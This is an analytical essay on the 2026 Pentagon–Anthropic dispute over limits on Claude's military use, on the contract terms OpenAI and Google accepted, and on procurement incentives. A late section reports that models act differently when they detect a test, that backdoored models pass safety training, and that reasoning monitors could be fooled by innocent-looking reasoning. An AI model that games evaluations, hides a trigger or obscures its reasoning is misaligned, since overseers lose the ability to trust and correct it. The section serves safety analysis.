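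Defense Secretary Hegseth wanted contracts that allowed "any lawful use". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog summary of a court ruling, Hegseth gave Amodei three days to agree on 24 February 2026, and Anthropic refused on 26 February. The Pentagon had threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act to make it remove its limits on Claude's use. Amodei called these threats contradictory, because one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential.

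President Trump banned Anthropic's products from the federal government about an hour before the deadline. Hegseth announced the supply-chain label shortly after the deadline, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). He said American forces would never be "held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech", Bloomberg's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) reported. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its staff to remove the products within 180 days.

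The Pentagon denied wanting either of the excluded uses. A spokesman quoted by DW said the military had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If that is true, the limits excluded nothing the Pentagon planned to do, and the dispute was over who decides which uses are allowed. The Pentagon's worry was reasonable, since a commander cannot easily make plans that depend on a supplier who might interpret the contract differently in a crisis. Amodei replied that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation.

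### What OpenAI and Google accepted

OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of the ban. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says that the company's technology may not direct autonomous weapons, carry out mass domestic surveillance or make high-stakes automated decisions. But the contract permits "all lawful purposes" and bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 allows some weapons to operate without a human directing them, so the contract may let the model direct those.

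OpenAI says a later policy change would not weaken the contract, because the contract refers to the rules as they stood. But the published wording includes the directive's date in the sentence about testing and not in the one about human control. That difference could matter because Trump has ordered a revision of the directive.

OpenAI's technical arrangements may be a stronger barrier. Its models run only in the cloud, with filters that the company controls and security-cleared OpenAI staff involved. A drone can't use a cloud model once jamming has cut its link. But the arrangement doesn't stop military staff from using a cloud model to help choose targets.

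On 2 March, soon after making the agreement, OpenAI added an explicit ban on intentional domestic surveillance, including through purchased personal data, and said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he should not have rushed a deal that "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

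Google accepted weaker terms in April, a day after more than 580 employees signed a letter opposing such a deal. The Next Web quotes a clause saying the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* reports that Google cannot veto how the government uses its models and must adjust its safety settings and filters on request. The clause therefore states an intention that Google has little power to enforce.

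| Company | General rule | Autonomous weapons | Surveillance of Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | National security use with two exceptions | No fully autonomous weapons | No mass surveillance |
| OpenAI | "All lawful purposes" | No independent control where law or policy requires a human | No intentional surveillance |
| Google | "Any lawful government purpose" | "Should not be used" without appropriate human oversight | "Should not be used" for mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight |

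On 1 May the War Department announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, for "lawful operational use" on classified networks.

The dispute is still in court. A federal court in California sided with Anthropic on a parallel designation under another law, but on 25 September the appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's decision. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The full court had not decided whether to rehear it by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would.

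### What the limits and the quarrel delayed

There is little sign that Anthropic's two limits delayed military adoption. Amodei wrote that, as far as the company knew, they had not slowed it. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the extent of the military's use supports his claim. In mid-March, more than two weeks after the ban, American forces were still using Anthropic's products in operations in Iran. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's AI chief expected to need more than a month just to begin the transition away from them.

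The dispute probably caused more delay than the limits did. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said in September that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Maven had moved months earlier. BBC News Mundo reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, about a month after the 180 days ran out (*El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026).

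Because Claude stayed in use while the Pentagon prepared its replacements, units may never have gone without a model. The switch more likely used up time that engineers could have spent building new systems instead of rebuilding a working one. It may also have had some benefit. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok "way faster", though he was defending his own department's decision.

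One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the difference on missing features, such as the ability to build software agents on the Pentagon's AI website. Installing Claude there would not by itself have added those features, so the ban alone does not explain the difference.

Michael also called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake, whatever one thinks of the dispute. The dispute would have done much less damage if a second supplier had already been on the classified networks.

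### Faults that a military buyer could miss

None of these contracts can ensure that a model does what its users intend. Withers and colleagues describe an experiment in which an AI learned to reach a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of an obstacle course. When researchers moved the coin, the AI ignored it and went to the right-hand end. It had learned the wrong goal, but nobody could tell until the coin was moved. A targeting system could have the same kind of fault, and improving its capabilities would then make it better at finding the wrong targets.

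War makes such faults more likely to appear, because an enemy creates situations that were absent from training. An armed force may also want a model to withhold secrets, mislead an enemy or help with a lawful attack, which conflicts with the honesty and harmlessness that developers usually train for. The model then has to do these things only for authorised people and purposes, which is harder to teach than a general rule.

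Unlike a missile on a test range, a model may behave better when it detects a test. In some of Anthropic's tests in 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated over 80 percent of the time that it might be under evaluation, compared with less than 10 percent for its predecessor. When researchers suppressed the parts of the network associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved more often. Anthropic had earlier shown that a model trained to misbehave only after a particular trigger could pass standard safety tests, and that further safety training did not remove the behaviour.

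Faults of this kind weaken the case for testing as a way to save time. In the example of a model that takes seven months to replace, a test that catches 80 percent of serious faults is worth up to 2.6 months of delay, but only up to 1.3 months if half of those faults stay hidden during the test. Running the same test for longer would not help much. Withers and colleagues recommend test environments that closely imitate real military networks, and exercises in which people play a model that works against its operators, to find out whether the safeguards would stop such a model.

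Buyers can also make faults harder to detect. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors can occasionally catch an intention to deceive in it. If the Pentagon rejected every model whose written reasoning looked bad, developers would have a reason to train models to write reasoning that looks innocent, which could hide the fault without removing it.

### What military buyers reward

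Withers and colleagues expect military demand to eventually favour careful developers. They write that models were not capable enough for consequential military work until recently. As that changes, they expect trust to become the main limit on adoption, because a commander who doubts a model will not give it access to secret data or control of a network. This applies Kathleen Hicks's argument about trust to frontier models, and it is plausible for uses where a mistake would do the most damage.

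The events of 2026 mostly suggest to AI developers that restricting military use is bad for business. The Pentagon expelled Anthropic, which had insisted on limits, and signed agreements with eight other suppliers. Stone (2026) reports in *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* that generals and investors began calling small defence AI companies.

The Pentagon punished Anthropic for limiting what customers may do with its models, not for testing them carefully. OpenAI kept control of its own filters and still got a contract. Some of the generals who called smaller companies may have wanted a backup supplier more than fewer limits. A military buyer could, without contradiction, demand both the freedom to use a model as it chooses and a model that rarely makes mistakes.

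A buyer's staff can see on the first day that a model is fast and refuses little, but they may need months to learn that it invents sources, and may never discover a rare fault in how it chooses targets. Withers and colleagues point out that outsiders can hardly assess whether a developer's alignment work is adequate, and that developers find it hard to divert staff and computing power from immediate competition. A company can therefore win a contract by removing a restriction, but it gains much less from reliability that the buyer cannot measure.

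Developers would have a stronger incentive to make their models reliable if armed forces measured reliability themselves. Congress has ordered the Pentagon to develop standard methods for assessing AI models, but the cuts to the Pentagon's test office may make that harder. Withers and colleagues also advise buying from at least two independent developers, so that one company's model can check another's work. The Pentagon now has several suppliers to choose from, although it has excluded the company that told it frontier models were not ready for fully autonomous weapons.
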